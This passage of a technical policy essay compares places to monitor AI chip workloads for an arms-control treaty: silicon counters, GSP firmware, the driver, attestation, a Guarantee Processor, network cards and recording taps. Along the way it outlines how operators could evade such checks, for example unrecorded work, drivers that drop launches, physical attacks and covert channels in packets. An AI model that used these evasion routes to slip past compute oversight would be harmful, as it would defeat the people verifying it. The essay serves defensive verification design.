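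The main exception to repeatability is the atomic addition, an instruction in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrive. It is rare in inference, but some training kernels use it in the backward pass. Cankaya didn't test training. Repeatable alternatives exist, and a rule could require them. Until someone shows that this works in a run on thousands of chips, a verifier checking training should expect to need some tolerance. Starting each check from the operator's own snapshot would at least keep small differences from building up over the whole run.

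Re-running also tests only the work that appears in the records. If the records account for nine-tenths of what 16,000 H100s could have done, the missing tenth is enough to reach 10^24 operations in 18 days. Cankaya's network devices would make it hard to send the resulting model out of the building unnoticed, but the operator could keep it inside. A current probe could help because it responds even to unrecorded work. Re-running the declared work during its reference sessions would help show that the probe's recordings were genuine.

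## Should silicon, firmware, the driver or something outside the chip interpret the workload?

Re-running declared work catches a cheat only if the records are genuine, and a kernel proof helps only if the approved kernel is the one that ran. Some component has to collect evidence on both points in a way the operator can't falsify. That component could be a circuit in the chip, the firmware, the driver or a device elsewhere in the building. The choice also affects how much the component can interpret by itself, because some levels receive names while others receive only addresses, and because some take years to change.

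The table compares five places for a monitor. The last column lists what each component could read, which may be much more than it reports.

| Place | What it observes | Who can alter it | Time to change its rules | Cost | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Every instruction on one chip | The manufacturer, before production | Years | Little chip area, but a long wait | Everything on the chip |
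| Firmware | Memory, settings and the set-up of each program, but probably not each launch | The manufacturer, which signs it | Weeks | Little hardware, but needs the manufacturer's help | Everything in the chip's memory |
| Driver | Code, kernel names, launches and arguments | The operator, unless attestation rules this out | Days | Low, plus the cost of confidential computing | Code and data |
| Separate processor or network card | Data entering and leaving a chip or server | Whoever holds the update keys | Days to months | Perhaps 1 to 2 per cent, with an unknown delay | All unencrypted data that passes through |
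| Network taps and an evaluation facility | Traffic at the edge of a cluster, and later the work behind it | Nobody, for fixed taps; both sides together, for the evaluation software | Days, and new rules also apply to old records | Target below 10 per cent | Hashes at the taps; prompts and weights in the facility |

### Silicon

A monitor built into the chip's circuits could count or examine every instruction, and software couldn't route work around it. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread over the chip, each of which reduces a "usage allowance" as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

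The delay is a bigger obstacle than the space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started work at the end of 2026, the monitored chips would displace the others between about September 2030 and late 2034.

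Circuits designed now would therefore have to interpret the kernels of the 2030s, and any that rely on recognising patterns would probably do so poorly. For example, a circuit that relied on the exponential unit to recognise attention would already have misclassified FlashAttention-4.

A plain count of operations would go out of date much more slowly. A chip can execute only the instructions its designers gave it, so they can build a counter that covers all of them. New number formats usually arrive with new chips, which can have new counters. But software can use old instructions in unexpected ways. When cuBLAS replaces one 32-bit product with nine 16-bit ones, the counter correctly records nine times as many operations as the model's code specifies, and someone has to decide which figure the rule applies to.

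Monitoring circuits are also hard to audit if they are spread throughout a secret design. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting them in separate blocks whose designs the manufacturer could publish without revealing the rest of the chip.

### Firmware

Firmware can change much faster than silicon. On NVIDIA's GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018, the GPU System Processor (GSP) takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host computer. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of its driver manual, the firmware files come with the driver, so an ordinary driver release can replace them. The manual also describes a setting that runs the driver without this firmware, so a verifier would need to confirm that the firmware was in use.

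Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how an H100 starts the GSP:

1. The driver copies the firmware files into the host's memory and sends their location, hashes and signatures to a smaller security processor on the GPU.
2. The security processor, which has already checked its own firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of GSP code and lets it run.
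3. That code copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

Signature checks stop an operator from running firmware it wrote itself. Petrie and Aarne add that chips with rollback protection also refuse older versions, so an operator can't go back to one with a known flaw. They warn that physical attacks can defeat signature checks on chips that aren't protected against such attacks.

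The GSP can reach the GPU's memory controllers, so its firmware could check for the changes in weights that training requires. It could sample 10,000 of the example layer's 67 million weights once a minute and detect when many had changed. The firmware would first have to locate the weights, though, and the code for that would need updates as frameworks changed.

The main objection to firmware is that everyone has to trust NVIDIA. A domestic regulator might accept this, since it can take the company to court. Another country would have to accept a large amount of closed code from an American company. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes one 62MB batch of files. They contain a whole section of NVIDIA's driver, which the company has split between the host and the GSP.

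### Which component receives each kernel launch?

A firmware monitor that read memory might still miss the GPU kernels, because programs can submit them without going through the GSP. NVIDIA's manual for its Volta GPUs describes registers for the part of the driver that runs inside each program. These registers let a program queue its commands and ring the doorbell without involving the operating-system kernel.

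After the doorbell write, the GPU schedules the queue. When the queue's turn comes, a hardware engine called the PBDMA checks it for new work. As Yan and colleagues explain, the engine then fetches the commands, parses them and passes them to the parts of the GPU that compute or copy data. So in ordinary operation, the PBDMA is the component on the GPU that receives every launch. NVIDIA would probably have to change the silicon to make the PBDMA log those launches.

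The GSP, by contrast, communicates only with the part of the driver inside the operating-system kernel, according to Gu and colleagues. It would receive requests to reserve memory or set up a queue, but not the launches that follow. It would also miss some uses of memory, because frameworks commonly reuse memory they have already reserved.

Accounts differ on what happens in confidential mode, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that every kernel submission in this mode crosses an encrypted channel to the GSP. It gives a measured time of 15.7 microseconds per submission with the mode on and 3.45 with it off.

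Those measurements show that something extra happens, but they don't show that the GSP receives the launch. Asad and Grunseid also found that any small encrypted transfer takes 3 to 6 microseconds to set up, so encrypting the commands could explain much of the delay. Gu and colleagues found evidence that programs submit protected work through two other components, a security processor called SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines. They couldn't follow the whole path because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed. Until NVIDIA documents that path, a monitor's designers shouldn't assume that the GSP receives launches in either mode.

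Other manufacturers use similar methods. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* explains that, on AMD GPUs, the operating-system kernel checks and creates a queue, and the application then writes its work there and rings the doorbell itself. Microsoft's *User mode work submission* notes that most current or upcoming GPUs with hardware scheduling have doorbells. Manufacturers want to avoid the delay of involving the operating-system kernel in each launch, so they are unlikely to add that delay back just to help a monitor.

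### The driver

The driver has more meaningful information about the workload than any other level on the machine. It loads the kernels, compiles PTX into machine code where necessary, and turns each launch into commands. An interpreter in the driver could use kernels' names and launch arguments, and its developers could update it as often as any other program.

Yan and colleagues' experiment shows how such a monitor could record every launch, because it paused a program at each doorbell write. A program can write to the doorbell directly only after the part of the driver in the operating-system kernel gives it access to the register. The researchers changed this step so that the program received an ordinary page of memory instead, and their code forwarded each write to the GPU. They had considered checking the memory at regular intervals, but launches are so frequent that this would have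 missed some.

The same experiment also shows why a verifier can't trust the driver's record on its own. An operator who can modify the driver could leave selected launches out of the record, so the verifier needs evidence of which driver is running.

### What does attestation prove?

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which code it has loaded. Gu and colleagues describe how it works on an H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with hashes of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. A verifier can then check the GPU in three steps:

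1. Follow the chain of certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate, using the verifier's own copy of the root, and check that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
2. Ask for a report and check its signature. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
3. Compare the hashes with NVIDIA's published values for that version of the driver and firmware.

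If everything matches, the verifier has confirmed that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware and settings. But the attestation report would be the same whether the GPU went on to train a model or run one. Attestation establishes which monitor is in place, and that monitor still has to interpret the workload.

The host computer can produce a similar statement. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the host, and the host's processor signs a measurement of the software this machine loads at startup. A verifier could use that measurement to confirm that the machine started with an agreed driver and interpreter. Petrie and Aarne describe a system by EQTY Lab that also uses a key to sign any code or data the machine loads later for training, so an auditor with the full logs can check the whole sequence.

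Running the interpreter inside an attested machine is probably the quickest way to get one that can be trusted, because most of the hardware already exists. It has two serious limits. The operator can run other work on the same chips outside the attested machine, so genuine records could still be incomplete. The operator also owns the building and so has physical access to the chips, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing doesn't cover.

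### Which levels does encryption blind?

NVIDIA designed confidential computing for customers who don't trust the owner of the machine they rent. It keeps outsiders, usually including a verifier, from reading a customer's work.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts and signs commands and kernels before they cross the link between host and GPU, so a device on that link would record only ciphertext. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between nearby GPUs, but on Hopper that traffic stays readable. Petrie and Aarne note that the mode also stops other devices in the server from reading the GPU's memory directly.

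Gu and colleagues measured how much visibility the host loses in confidential mode. They read all 4.2 million positions in the block of registers through which a host normally manages an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02 per cent in confidential mode. Some details of the management requests to the GSP were still readable, but not their contents. The researchers recommended that NVIDIA encrypt those details too, so a monitor shouldn't rely on them.

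Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A method such as Wave, which estimates a model's size from those counters, wouldn't work in that mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters, so the hardware could support both at once. NVIDIA could perhaps let signed firmware read the counters and report only an agreed result, which would suit a verifier better than either mode.

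Monitors in the silicon, the firmware or the driver of the confidential machine can still read the data because they are inside the protected area. A current probe on the power cable should still work too, because encryption doesn't hide electricity use. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPUs used about the same amount of energy with confidential mode on, and sometimes less because they spent more time waiting.

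The slowdown depends on the workload and how it is configured. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing vendor, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference on B200s and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight B200s. Inference with standard settings could be 30 to 40 per cent slower. A 10 per cent loss of speed would add about a week to a 65-day training run.

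### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to recognise one workload using the driver, firmware and silicon together. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers struggled to find any. The driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, launched that February, checked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half when it found them. To stop owners from removing this limiter, NVIDIA added what it called a secure handshake between the driver, the firmware and the chip. It extended the limiter to several other cards a few months later.

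Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. Every miner had to compute the same public function, because the network would reject any other result. The function also had a distinctive pattern of random reads from a data set of several gigabytes.

The limiter nevertheless failed in a little over a year. NVIDIA mistakenly released one driver without it, and mining programs found ways to recover the cards' full speed. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limiter with a driver update soon afterwards.

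A monitor for training would face a harder task, since an operator can change the model, the kernels and even the training method. The limiter also helped the people trying to defeat it by slowing the card immediately, so they could change their program and measure the speed to see whether the change had worked. A monitor that reported to a verifier later would not give an operator this feedback.

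In other ways the limiter had an easier job than a treaty monitor. It could succeed commercially by making the cards less attractive to miners, even if it didn't stop every miner. A country that signed a treaty would want to know about every large violation.

### A separate processor beside the chip

Some of these problems come from asking a complicated, secret product to monitor itself. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) instead propose a separate Guarantee Processor between the AI chip and the systems it communicates with. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both, and would wipe their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The processor could read the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and some of the chip's internal state. It would then sign a short claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a given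 number of operations.

The processor's design would be public, and its rules could change. The owner alone could update them, or an update could require the approval of several states. The system might also require a new version every three months and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it. This would keep the interpreter up to date with new kernels, but anyone whose approval was required could switch off the chips by withholding it.

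Petrie and Aarne guess that extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent would ordinarily be acceptable, about 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. They would like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a per cent of the chip's computing power. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through such a processor.

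That overhead depends on where the processor sits. An H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 900 over NVLink and 128 over the link to the wider network. Using Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations to encrypt a byte, encrypting this traffic would take about 11, 3 and 0.5 per cent of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic capacity, respectively. Dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently, but a processor closer to the memory would still observe more and have a higher overhead.

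The cheapest place to interpret the workload may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of a cluster. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can handle up to 800 gigabits a second. Data-centre companies can replace them without redesigning the GPU, as Amazon does with its own cards. A monitor on the card could record which servers exchange data, and could read the accelerators' memory if the manufacturer allowed it.

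But a network card doesn't handle traffic between GPUs connected by NVLink. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs this way. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 6.5 × 10^16 16-bit operations a second. They would pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in less than two days, and reach its limit of 10^24 in about six months, without sending any gradients through a network card. A verifier would need to monitor the rack's internal connections too, or have the card read memory as well as traffic.

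### Network taps that only record

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their device makes no attempt to interpret the traffic:

1. It rewrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, using random numbers to which both the operator and the verifier contribute. It also removes information hidden in the packets' timing.
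2. It computes hashes of the contents.
3. It sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else has left.

The operator keeps the contents, and the verifier can later have samples checked in a separate evaluation facility, such as the sealed set of computers described in the previous section. If the data doesn't match the hashes, the operator fails the check.

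The verifier's tap needs very little code, which leaves few ways to attack it, and it doesn't have to change when someone writes a new kernel. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the complete system below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

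Storage could be substantial. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. If half of the 690 billion daily tokens in the earlier chatbot example were in answers, the packaging alone would take up about 69 terabytes a day, or 25 petabytes a year. The operator could instead store only what it needs to reproduce the rest exactly.

Traffic at the edge of the data centre is far from the silicon but easier to interpret, because prompts and answers cross the edge as text, while connections between accelerators mostly carry blocks of numbers. Taps there suit rules about use. They reveal less about training, because a run can take in its data at the start and then send out almost nothing for 65 days.

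Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and don't directly prevent the work itself. A power meter would help detect that work. If the operator declared a busy chatbot, but the chips drew full power for weeks and sent out few answers, the verifier would know that something was wrong.

### Interpret on the chip, or record and interpret later?

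*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a classic paper by Saltzer, Reed and Clark about computer networks, bears on this choice. It considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet for errors, but a disk or a computer's memory may also corrupt the file. The program therefore has to compare the whole copy with the original at the end, however reliable the network is.

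Saltzer, Reed and Clark described a failure at MIT, where the network checked data on every link, but one of the computers connecting the networks sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data internally. None of the checks covered that step, and the fault corrupted source files for an operating system. They concluded that lower levels can't completely provide a function that depends on knowledge only the end points have, though a partial version at a lower level may still be worth having to improve performance.

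The operator knows what a job is for and the verifier knows the rule about AI, but the chip has neither piece of information unless someone supplies it. An interpreter on the chip in March could not have determined that the developer would train on the mathematics problems in June, but an evaluation facility with records from both months could work this out. The end-to-end argument therefore favours simple recording at low levels and interpretation elsewhere.

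Supporters of on-chip interpretation reply, with good reason, that the argument assumes honest end points. Someone copying a file wants the copy to be correct, but an operator may want the verifier's check to fail. Some low-level component therefore has to produce evidence that the operator can't change, even if it can't interpret the evidence completely.

They can also argue that interpreting the workload afterwards may be too late. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 43 hours. A verifier who examined the records once a week could find the model already finished, and only something on or beside the chips could have stopped the run in time. Taps might keep the model inside the building, but its owner could still use it there.

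This is a good reason to put an alarm on the chip, but the alarm doesn't have to interpret kernels. The counting method in the previous section needs only operation counts and a record of which chips exchanged data. An alarm using that method could pause a job near the limit until someone had examined the records. Saltzer, Reed and Clark allowed for this kind of partial low-level function, and the alarm would go out of date slowly enough to build into silicon.

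Kernels now change quickly, which is one argument for interpreting the workload in firmware or a Guarantee Processor. Developers could update the interpreter to keep up, and it could still stay close to the data and act at once. It could also report only a yes or no, which would reveal less than sending records to another facility. This looks like the best long-term design for a domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer. An attested driver could do a similar job sooner, but with weaker protection against an operator with unrestricted physical access.

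Rival states would find it harder to agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture without adding circuits or changing the layout, and that such sabotage is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Petrie and Aarne's best answer is to buy three Guarantee Processors, each from a different manufacturer, and follow the majority. That would protect against one bad supplier, but a state might doubt that the suppliers were independent.

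The case for recording is strongest between rivals, because each side can examine the same evidence on its own computers and they share only simple parts such as glass splitters. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so an operator has to fool future interpreters as well as present ones.

But a recorder has to capture enough for later interpretation. The secure logs for virtual machines could leave out whatever the processor would repeat exactly. Accelerators can also repeat much of their work, but a log of traffic at the edge contains no information about a job that the operator never declared. Cankaya proposes adding memory tests and an account of how the operator used the available hardware. Researchers still have to show that these measures work on a large cluster whose operator is trying to cheat.

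Taps and power meters are the more realistic choice for a treaty in the next few years, because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Operation counters could follow in new chips, and Guarantee Processors could follow if the parties came to trust them. The code that recognises particular kernels should stay in software that both sides can replace, since it will probably need changes several times a year.
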